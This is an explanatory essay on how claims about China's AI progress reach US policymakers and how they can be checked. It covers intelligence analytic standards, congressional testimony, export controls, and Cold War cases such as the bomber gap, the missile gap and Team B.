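# Checking claims about a rival's AI progress before they shape policy

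## How claims about a rival's AI reach officials, and what evidence is asked of them

A race claim is a statement about a rival country's artificial intelligence (AI) that someone offers as a reason for policy. It may concern how good the rival's AI is, how fast it is improving, what the rival puts into it, or what the rival aims to achieve with it. For US officials, the rival today is usually China. Talk of an AI race between the two countries took hold in Washington after 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, companies and officials have since used it to argue for larger defence budgets, lighter regulation of American firms, and US export controls that limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.

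The Biden administration restricted chip sales to hold China back. Nvidia, the American company whose chips were restricted, called such controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both positions depend on assumptions about how advanced China's AI is, and an official choosing between them needs to know how well supported those assumptions are.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and adjusting these numbers step by step until the program predicts the data well. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, and analysts measure it in operations, chip-hours or chips. Some developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model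 over the internet, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test.

### Level, speed, resources and intent

Claims about level concern what the rival's AI can do now, usually compared with one's own. The comparison is often stated as a lag, which is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other matching it, usually in months. The natural evidence is a test of both sides' best models on the same tasks under the same conditions. A lag means little unless the claim names the ability, since a country may trail by a year in one skill and by a month in another.

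A claim about speed needs at least two such measurements, taken in the same way at different dates. Suppose an American model reaches some level in January and a Chinese model reaches it in July. The lag is six months, but we can't tell from that number alone whether China is catching up, keeping pace or falling behind. If an American model reaches the next level the following January and a Chinese model follows in May, the lag has shrunk to four months, which is some evidence that China is catching up. Neither a single impressive release nor a count of releases can show whether the lag is changing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, described a Chinese boom in generative AI and pointed to the rapid emergence of a large number of Chinese models. That is evidence of activity, which may or may not narrow the lag.

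Resources are the money, researchers, electricity and chips a country devotes to AI. The evidence for claims about resources is a count, and the main difficulty is whether it covers the same things for both countries. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Officials can't interpret that ratio without knowing whose spending it includes, what the money was spent on, and what the spending is measured relative to. Even a sound count measures inputs, so it is evidence about a country's AI level only to the extent that those inputs turn into good models.

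The remaining claims are about intent, meaning what the rival's government or companies plan to do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. Evidence for such a claim could be a published plan, a budget line, an order, an intercepted message, or behaviour that would make little sense without the plan. A published plan is the easiest to get, but it establishes only a declared aim, and governments declare many aims that they do not fund. They also pursue some that they never declare, so the absence of a document does little to show that there is no plan.

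Speakers often combine the four kinds of claim. "China is racing to overtake us" makes a claim about intent, one about speed and, in the word "overtake", one about level. Good evidence for any of them can make the others seem better supported than they are.

### The intelligence route, and the estimate that changed it

The agencies' most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment on a single question. Representatives of the agencies go through the draft line by line, a process that often takes several months and can take more than a year. The estimates are classified, but the agencies publish an annual threat assessment, which their heads also present to Congress in person. On 19 March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told the House intelligence committee that the agencies assess China to be "the most capable competitor" in AI and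 that they assess it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). She stressed that these were the agencies' assessments and not her personal opinions.

That distinction matters because analysts work under written rules of evidence, largely because American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons in 2002. That autumn Congress asked for an estimate of those weapons, and the agencies produced one in less than a month. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and searchers found no such weapons. The agencies had misjudged rivals before, as with Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s, but this was the failure that led Congress to legislate on how analysts should reason.

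On 9 July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a 511-page report on prewar intelligence about Iraq. Its staff had reviewed more than 45,000 documents and interviewed over 200 people, and the members unanimously supported the overall conclusions, according to a summary reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, quotes the central finding that the intelligence estimate's judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reports that the committee blamed a series of failures, above all in analytic tradecraft, the methods analysts use to draw conclusions from reports. The committee also blamed "groupthink" at the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005).

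Five months later Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. Much of the act, including the new post of director of national intelligence, was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its provisions on analysis addressed the kind of fault the committee had found over Iraq. The act required the director to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft. The director's office (ODNI) turned this duty into Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in 2007 and replaced it with a fuller version in 2015.

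Analysts who follow ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) must first identify the sources behind a judgment. They should also say what affects the quality of those sources: how close the source was to the facts, how old the information is, and whether the source had a motive or may have been deceived. A reader given a figure on Chinese chip production would then learn whether it came from customs records, an informant, or a company with something to sell.

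Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills a gap in what the agencies know, analysts should state it, explain what follows if it is wrong, and name the signs that would change their judgment. For example, anyone who measures China's lag in AI by the models Chinese companies have released is assuming that those companies are not holding back much better ones.

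Under the directive, analysts should also consider alternative hypotheses that would explain the same facts. A Chinese model might score high on a public test because it is very capable, or because its developer trained it on the test's questions, and the two explanations call for different policies. Considering alternatives is especially important when uncertainty is great or when an unlikely event would have large consequences.

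For likelihood ODNI prescribes the vocabulary. Analysts choose their terms from one of two sets of words, each tied to a band of probability:

| Term | Equivalent in the second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
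| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence in a judgment reflects the quality of the grounds for it and is separate from the likelihood of the event. An analyst might think it likely that a Chinese company will match a given American model within the year but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one source. To avoid confusing the two, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

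In 2025 ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to "displace" the United States by 2030 as the most influential country in AI. On the intelligence agencies' scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95 to 99 percent. That is the probability that the strategy exists, not that it will succeed. If the chance that it exists is 97 percent and, purely for illustration, such a strategy has a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that China has the strategy and succeeds with it is about 29 percent. A busy reader who notices "almost certainly", "displace" and "2030" may come away thinking the chance of success is more than three times as high.

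A year later, ODNI (2026) dropped the probability word and wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". Perhaps the analysts regarded the aim as a fact, since Beijing had published a similar one in 2017. Under the directive, they are still supposed to tell readers when a major judgment has changed and why, but the passage on AI has no such explanation. ODNI also didn't put a number of months on the phrase "most capable competitor", which would be true whether China was two months or two years behind.

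The unclassified assessments also cite few sources. In 2025 ODNI cited "some forecasts" that China's technology sectors would make up as much as 23 percent of its economy, without naming the forecasters. It put combined Chinese state investment in "priority technologies", including AI, microelectronics and biotechnology, at hundreds of billions of dollars. Officials with security clearances may see the sources, but most of the public and most journalists who report the claims do not.

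ICD 203 binds analysts in the intelligence agencies, but not the president, cabinet members or legislators who repeat what the analysts wrote. In a later inquiry on Iraq, the Senate committee compared the Bush administration's public statements with the intelligence of the time. Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that the intelligence did not support several specific claims, and that some of the inaccuracies were the administration's own, with no basis in the agencies' judgments.

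The agencies rely on their own staff to enforce the standards. Each agency reviews its own products against them, ODNI reviews products from across the agencies and reports to Congress every year, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. This system was under strain in 2026. Three people led ODNI that year. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that the acting director removed roughly 50 career and political staff in less than a week in June. By November the CIA was reluctant to lend staff to the council that drafts the national estimates, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026). Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and the withdrawal of clearances are teaching analysts that silence is their only job security. It is not publicly known whether any of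 this has affected a judgment about AI.

### Testimony and letters

Companies bring claims about the AI race to Congress themselves, and the law requires much less of them. A witness under oath commits perjury by stating something material that he or she does not believe. A second statute covers knowingly and wilfully false statements in a committee's investigation or review, even if the witness is not under oath. Because both offences depend on the speaker's state of mind, a witness who sincerely believes a wrong number breaks no law by presenting it. No statute requires a witness to prove a claim, describe its source or mention the evidence on the other side. Forecasts and statements about a foreign government's ambitions are even harder to punish, since prosecutors would have to show that the witness did not believe them.

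The testimony of Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at the AI company Anthropic, is a good example because it is more careful than the law requires. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 that the United States led at the frontier, and that the best American-designed chips were around four times more capable than China's best. Chhabra said American-designed chips were also in far greater supply, likely by about a hundredfold, but that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, over ten times the American addition. Chhabra also said that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies, and argued for keeping strict controls on chips and refusing China the H200, an Nvidia chip, and others in its class.

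Chhabra's footnotes cite testimony that two Commerce Department officials, Jeffrey Kessler and Howard Lutnick, gave to Congress the previous June as the source for the chip comparison. For the statement that China depends on foreign chip design and manufacturing, they cite a Newsweek opinion article by a sitting congressman, Bill Huizenga. Other notes cite the Wall Street Journal and think tanks. So some of the evidence that the senators received in the company's statement had originally come from officials and legislators. The figures may well be right, but a senator who wanted to know how they were measured would have had to trace them back at least one step further.

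The strongest evidence Chhabra offered was a quotation from Xi Jinping, who told a Politburo session in April 2025 that China must "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key core technologies. A leader has little reason to invent such a weakness, although Xi may also have wanted to spur officials on. Anthropic has an interest too, since it competes with the Chinese developers whom the controls would hold back.

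Letters don't have to meet even the standard for testimony. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "America Must Win the AI War". A code in the ad linked to a letter on China's surging capabilities and a five-point plan.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. Three ideas came up repeatedly: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are defending American values against rival systems, the last of which Leach calls AI nationalism.

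Leach's most useful finding is that senators tended to drop the caveats industry witnesses had included. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped one day to help with problems such as climate change and cancer, but said, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Leach concludes that shared narratives stood in for evidence. China came up in the same way when William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead" and Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

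Leach picked representative passages and did not count how often caveats disappeared. The study's clearest examples concern AI's benefits, so extending its findings to claims about China is an inference, though a plausible one. Industry's share of the witnesses is also unclear, because Leach counts 21 people who testified but elsewhere gives industry "ten of sixteen" participants. Leach is a critic who holds that AI models only copy and predict, but the transcripts show the loss of Altman's caveat whether or not that view is right.

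### Commissions, think tanks and the press

Congress also appoints commissions to study a subject and recommend laws. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which dates from 2000, must report every year on the national security implications of trade with China. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covered the AI "tech stack", among other topics. The temporary National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had more influence on AI policy. Under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, it warned in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022.

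Commissions hold hearings and publish their sources, which opens their claims to more scrutiny than a letter gets. But ICD 203 does not cover commissions, and outsiders cannot check some of what they know. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* that it had received both classified and unclassified briefings and had put key insights from them in the public report or a classified annex.

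Think tanks set their own standards of evidence, and some send drafts to outside reviewers, though none has to. Their work can also correct claims about a race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing on different axes of progress from American developers. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan identifies these axes as efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Funding and careers connect think tanks to the other routes by which claims reach officials. The philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy has funded both RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and people who had overlapped at the Georgetown center, including Chhabra, did key work on the 2022 export controls. Transformer, which describes these links, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

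A claim has usually lost some of its wording by the time it reaches the press. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quoted the 2025 assessment's phrase "multifaceted, national-level strategy" but left out "almost certainly", which expressed the probability. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reported the 2026 judgment accurately, then used it to argue about how fast Washington should respond. Editors have their own rules on sourcing and correction, but no outside body requires articles about Chinese AI to meet a standard of proof.

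Lobbyists have even more freedom. American law makes them register and report their spending, but it doesn't check whether their arguments are true. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests of powerful models, a website with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to roll back copyright limits on training data.

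### Four ways to check a claim

None of these routes requires anyone to check whether a claim is true before an official acts on it. Analysts inside and outside government have four main ways to check.

Compute tracking means estimating how much computing power a country or company has, or how much went into a particular model. Analysts base these estimates on technical papers, the size of data centres and their electricity demand. The estimates are direct evidence of resources, but the level of AI capability can only be inferred from them.

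Analysts use chip and export data, such as production figures, sales records, customs statistics and smuggling cases, to estimate how many AI chips a country has. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts often convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power.

In publication analysis, researchers count papers, citations and patents, and read technical reports and official plans. These sources can show where a country's scientists are working and what its government has declared, but not what either keeps secret.

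Capability evaluation, in which testers run a rival's models and score the results, is the most direct way to check how capable those models are. Repeating the same tests over time also measures how fast the rival is progressing. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Testers can examine an open-weight model on their own machines without its developer's consent. They can test a closed model only through whatever access the developer sells, and they cannot test a model that the developer has kept in-house.

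## Soviet bombers and missiles, 1955-1976

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies had to estimate the weapons of a country they could barely observe. The Soviet Union closed most of its territory to foreigners, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no spies with access to its missile programme. Where analysts lacked evidence, they relied on assumptions. Between 1955 and 1976 the United States went through three alarms about Soviet nuclear strength: the bomber gap, the missile gap and the report of a panel known as Team B. The forecasts behind all three were far too high. Historians can show this because the CIA has since declassified many of its estimates.

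The agencies also greatly underestimated Soviet progress, beginning with the atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably get one in mid-1953. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. Keith Brewer of US naval intelligence, who had worked at the wartime nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge, refused for years to believe it. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Within a year of the test, the CIA was overestimating the Soviet arsenal. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* points out that a CIA memorandum of August 1950 credited the Soviets with 25 bombs available for use when they had no stockpile of ready weapons.

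### The bomber gap

By 1954 the Soviet Union had a jet bomber, the Bison to Americans, that might be able to reach the United States. On 13 July 1955, at the Aviation Day display in Moscow, American air attachés counted 28 Bisons flying past in three groups. US Air Force intelligence analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they had flown, and concluded that the factory was working much faster than previously thought. In 1956 US intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States within four or five years. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons.

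In a popular version of the story, the same planes circled out of sight and flew past again. Kaplan notes in Bird and Bird that some intelligence analysts suggested this years later, but nobody has confirmed it. The estimate was unsound even if the attachés counted correctly, because doubling the count made sense only if the Soviets had kept half their bombers on the ground, and a government showing off its air force has every reason to fly all the bombers it has.

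Analysts repeated the mistake with photographs. On 9 July 1956 a U-2, a CIA spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters of the time to reach, photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad. Analysts multiplied that number by the number of Soviet bomber bases and estimated an enormous fleet, but the 30 aircraft were all the Bisons the Soviets had.

Much of the forecast came from calculations about a factory that no American could enter. Analysts estimated the floor space of the Fili plant in Moscow from photographs German pilots had taken during the Second World War and from the attachés' reports of new buildings. They then inferred how many bombers an efficient factory of that size could make. To this they applied a "learning curve", a rule from American aircraft companies about how quickly output rises as workers gain experience, and they assumed that the plant ran two shifts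 and that the Soviets would soon open a second plant. The Air Force treated the result, which was the most bombers the Soviets could build, as a forecast of how many they would build.

The Air Force thought the Soviets would try that hard because American studies had concluded that an attacker would need about 500 long-range bombers to destroy targets in the United States, and analysts assumed the Soviets wanted to destroy them. This belief about Soviet aims led analysts to expect about 500 bombers, and the factory calculation appeared to confirm that number. Under ICD 203, analysts today would have to label the belief as an assumption.

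Edward Proctor's economists at the CIA found a way to check Bison output. They had studied the markings on Soviet factory goods, and the attachés' long-range photographs showed the tail numbers of some Bisons. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Another set of numbers indicated when each aircraft was made, and the time between batches was too short for the factory to have built the missing planes. The factory was evidently making Bisons in batches of five, not the batches of ten on which the Air Force's calculation depended.

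Air Force officers replied that the sample was too small. The objection was fair in principle, but a small sample can settle this kind of question. If each batch had contained ten aircraft, about half the aircraft should have had numbers ending in 5 or higher. The chance of photographing ten bombers at random and finding none with such a number would be about one in a thousand.

The Air Force also had money at stake, because a large Soviet bomber force justified a large American one and a bigger share of the defence budget than the Army or Navy received. Army intelligence sided with the CIA's economists, and the Army stood to gain from that position too.

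The Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers in service, plus about 50 converted into tankers for in-flight refuelling, according to Garthoff. The forecasts of 1955 to 1957 had been for 700 to 800. The error over tankers was even larger. In 1954 the agencies expected 850 by 1959, and the Soviets acquired about 70. American planners wanted many tankers for their own bombers and assumed that Soviet planners did too.

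The United States meanwhile built almost 750 B-52 bombers and more than 2,000 shorter-range B-47s. The B-47 entered service before the air show, so the scare explains only part of this build-up, but it gave the Air Force a strong argument for speeding up B-52 production.

### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour, and in the 1950s neither side had any defence against one. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957. On 4 October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

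On 7 November 1957, a panel of outside experts delivered a secret report to President Dwight Eisenhower. He had asked the panel, whose first chairman was Rowan Gaither, to evaluate shelters against nuclear attack. The members went well beyond this task. They concluded that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in ICBM research and called for a 50 percent rise in military spending. Their missile figures came from Air Force intelligence. Eisenhower largely ignored the Gaither report, but its conclusions soon leaked to the press.

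The agencies jointly estimated on 12 November that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in service by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. In Bird and Bird, Kaplan argues that no solid evidence supported this number, and that the Air Force had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the 500. Garthoff writes that by December the agencies were forecasting up to 500 by mid-1961; the Soviets actually had four that year.

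Soviet propaganda also influenced CIA analysts. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. According to the CIA history in Bird and Bird, CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev wanted the West to believe that he had many missiles, so his boast was poor evidence that he had them.

There were signs that the forecasts were wrong. CIA scientists could follow Soviet missile tests by radar and by intercepting the missiles' radio signals, and by the summer of 1958 they had recorded only six ICBM tests. Analysts had to decide how long to wait for something to happen before concluding that it wouldn't, a problem Kaplan calls the dilemma of negative evidence.

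One good way to check claims about Soviet missiles was to work out in advance how much evidence a large programme would produce. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been 15. It concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not the crash effort the agencies had assumed. CIA analysts also asked American missile contractors what deploying hundreds of ICBMs involved. The answers implied up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Work on that scale should have left plenty of traces, but the analysts could not find them.

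Air Force analysts instead attributed the small number of tests to success. They held that the Soviets had stopped testing because the missile worked and were already deploying it. Air Force officers also compiled a long list of suspected launch sites. An interagency group evaluated about 95 of them in 1960. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and classed four others as possible.

Each service's estimate of Soviet missiles matched its interests. The Air Force wanted thousands of missiles and gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Companies had interests too. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing Soviet tests. Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions, took Lanphier to see the CIA's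 director, Allen Dulles. An interagency committee under an Air Force colonel investigated and found nothing to support the claim. It suspected Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

The table compares the agencies' forecasts, made at different dates, of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963. According to the CIA history, the actual number was 91.

| Date of estimate | CIA or joint figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
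|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | 200 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 | agreed with joint figure |

Until September 1961 the Army and Navy had the most accurate estimates. Few people at the CIA or the Air Force took their figures seriously, partly because of the budget rivalry and partly because naval intelligence had been so wrong about the Soviet bomb. Both were good reasons to examine the figures closely, but neither showed they were wrong.

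### The evidence Eisenhower kept secret

Eisenhower had two reasons to doubt the missile gap. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, had gone through the old estimates to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and reported that the gap depended on assumptions about production, including a second Bison factory that the Soviets never built. Eisenhower also had U-2 photographs, which showed the missile test ranges in detail but no large force of ICBMs anywhere else.

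Congress did not know about the flights, and hardly anyone else outside the top levels of government did. When Symington told Eisenhower in August 1958 that the intelligence agencies were misleading him, the president replied, without explaining, that Symington's sources could not know everything the most senior officials knew. Such assurances sounded complacent to the Democrats, who were hearing the Air Force's numbers.

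The Soviet government had tracked the flights from the beginning and protested about them, but secrecy kept the American public from learning that the United States was violating Soviet airspace. Publishing the pictures would have put the programme at risk and embarrassed both governments, so the president knew the evidence while voters and most legislators heard only the claim. A similar problem arose in June 2026 with the order to stop publishing US test results on AI.

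Publication might not have ended the argument anyway. U-2 pilots had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and had not reached Plesetsk, in northern Russia, where the agencies suspected an ICBM base. Francis Gary Powers was on his way there on 1 May 1960 when Soviet forces shot down his U-2, which ended the flights over the country. The estimate that followed in August contained 36 dissenting footnotes.

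John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes him telling a television audience that October that "the Soviet Union made the great breakthrough in space and in missiles". Dulles had briefed Kennedy in July. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common belief that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he took office. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, goes further and writes that CIA briefers told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap. That is hard to reconcile with the CIA's own forecast at the time that the Soviets would have 400 launchers by mid-1963. Kennedy probably heard that the evidence was weak and the agencies divided, which should have made him more careful.

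In February 1961 Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. Kennedy then said it was too early to judge. One line in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* sums up his defence: "I want us to err on the side of security."

Many intelligence officers had reasoned the same way. Garthoff explains that they tended to assume the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending more on defence than necessary. They gave little thought to whether the Soviets would respond to American weapons by building more of their own.

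### The satellite photographs of 1961

The CIA had been developing a camera satellite, Corona, since 1958. In August 1960 a Corona satellite sent back its first film, which contained more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had produced. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered far more ground. Coverage mattered most because, although one photograph could prove that a base existed, analysts could show that there was no large force only by looking at nearly every place where the Soviets could have put one.

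Even so, the June 1961 estimate changed only partly. In an annex, the CIA (1961) explained that its bomber numbers came mainly from good information on production and units, while its missile numbers relied much more on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking. The agencies' missile figures for that month ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a briefing paper in the State Department's records.

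Other evidence arrived that spring and summer. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had almost no ICBMs. In June and July satellites photographed two ICBM complexes under construction, which showed analysts what a real one looked like.

On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and the upper figure allowed for sites they had missed. Many previously suspected sites were empty, and two of the five complexes that the agencies had confirmed or thought possible were in places they had not suspected.

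The Air Force dissented again and put the mid-1961 number at about 50. The joint forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125, and the actual number fell within that range. The agencies could forecast two years ahead because a launch complex took at least a year and a half to bring into use, so most of the launchers of 1963 would soon be visible as construction sites.

The Soviets had decided to deploy only a handful of their first ICBM, which was bulky and needed fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, and to wait for a better one. By then the United States had already started or accelerated about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at once, and in 1961 it had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union. Lyndon Johnson, who had led Senate hearings on the missile gap, said privately as president in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown the guesses to be "way off" and that "we were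 building things we didn't need to build."

### The build-up that the agencies missed

After 1961 the agencies could count Soviet launchers accurately, and they began to underestimate how many the Soviets would build. These are the joint forecasts that Garthoff compares with the real numbers:

| Date of estimate | Forecast of ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
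| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, whose 1960 estimate had been far too high, forecast only 600 to 900 for 1970 in its 1964 dissent. Estimates for the current year and the next one or two were good throughout. Satellites could photograph a silo once workers started digging, but they could not detect a decision to dig hundreds more in five years' time.

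For the later years, the analysts had to rely on beliefs about what Soviet leaders wanted. They assumed that the Soviets would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would be enough. Garthoff observes that the United States also wanted mainly to deter, but it was building more than 1,000. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* adds that the forecasters failed to see how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match American missiles.

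The agencies made a similar error about missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the number reached 709. American analysts thought of Europe as a secondary theatre, but it was a main one for Soviet planners, who faced NATO forces close to their border.

Analysts who had underestimated the Soviet build-up of the 1960s had little credibility left when they judged in the 1970s that the Soviets were not seeking victory in a nuclear war.

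### Team B

The best-known critic was Albert Wohlstetter, a professor at the University of Chicago. In the 1950s he had worked at RAND, an Air Force-funded research institute, where he argued that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy America's ability to strike back. RAND's analysts tested such conclusions by changing their assumptions, a method called sensitivity analysis. They tried 150 or 250 Soviet missiles in place of 500 and believed they were being generous. They did not know that some agencies were forecasting only 50, because RAND received the Air Force's estimates and, after 1958, no longer got the joint ones.

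In his 1974 article "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", Wohlstetter accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployments. He was right about the estimates of the mid-1960s. But by 1974, a 1972 arms agreement had capped the number of launchers on both sides, and the disagreement had moved to the quality of Soviet missiles and the purpose behind them.

Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, proposed that a group with more sceptical views of the Soviet Union examine the same secret data and write a rival estimate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused in 1975. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Sixteen experts formed three teams to study air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet strategic objectives. The team on strategic objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous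 as Team B.

A rival team can be useful because it forces the regular analysts to defend their assumptions. But the members of Pipes's panel already believed that the agencies were too relaxed about the Soviet threat, so they were unlikely to find cases where the agencies had overstated it. The panel's conclusions reached the press soon after Jimmy Carter won the election that November.

Team B's argument about submarine detection is the clearest example of reasoning from missing evidence. Navies usually find submarines by sound. The regular analysts had found no sign that the Soviets were developing another workable method, and they judged that the Soviets would not deploy one within ten years. In Team B's favour, the US Navy had refused to show its data to either Team B or the CIA, and the panel was right that the chance of a secret programme was above zero. But Team B mistakenly treated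 the lack of information as ominous when, Garthoff writes, it should have been reassuring.

Finding no evidence of a secret programme is not normally a reason to think one more likely, even when intelligence is poor. Suppose analysts think a programme is as likely to exist as not, and would miss a real one 60 percent of the time. In 100 such cases, they would miss 30 of the 50 real programmes and also find nothing in the 50 cases without one. A programme therefore exists in 30 of the 80 cases where they find nothing, so the probability falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. If they would miss a real programme 95 percent of the time, it falls only to about 49 percent, and finding nothing is almost worthless as evidence. Finding nothing can be a reason for more alarm when a country with nothing to hide would normally leave some trace, for example if its scientists had published regularly on a subject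 and suddenly stopped.

Around 1960 George Keegan, an intelligence officer in the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, was already claiming in briefings that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barns and monasteries. By 1976 he was head of Air Force intelligence. That December he dissented in the official estimate, writing that the Soviets had made great strides towards being able to win a war "at all levels of conflict".

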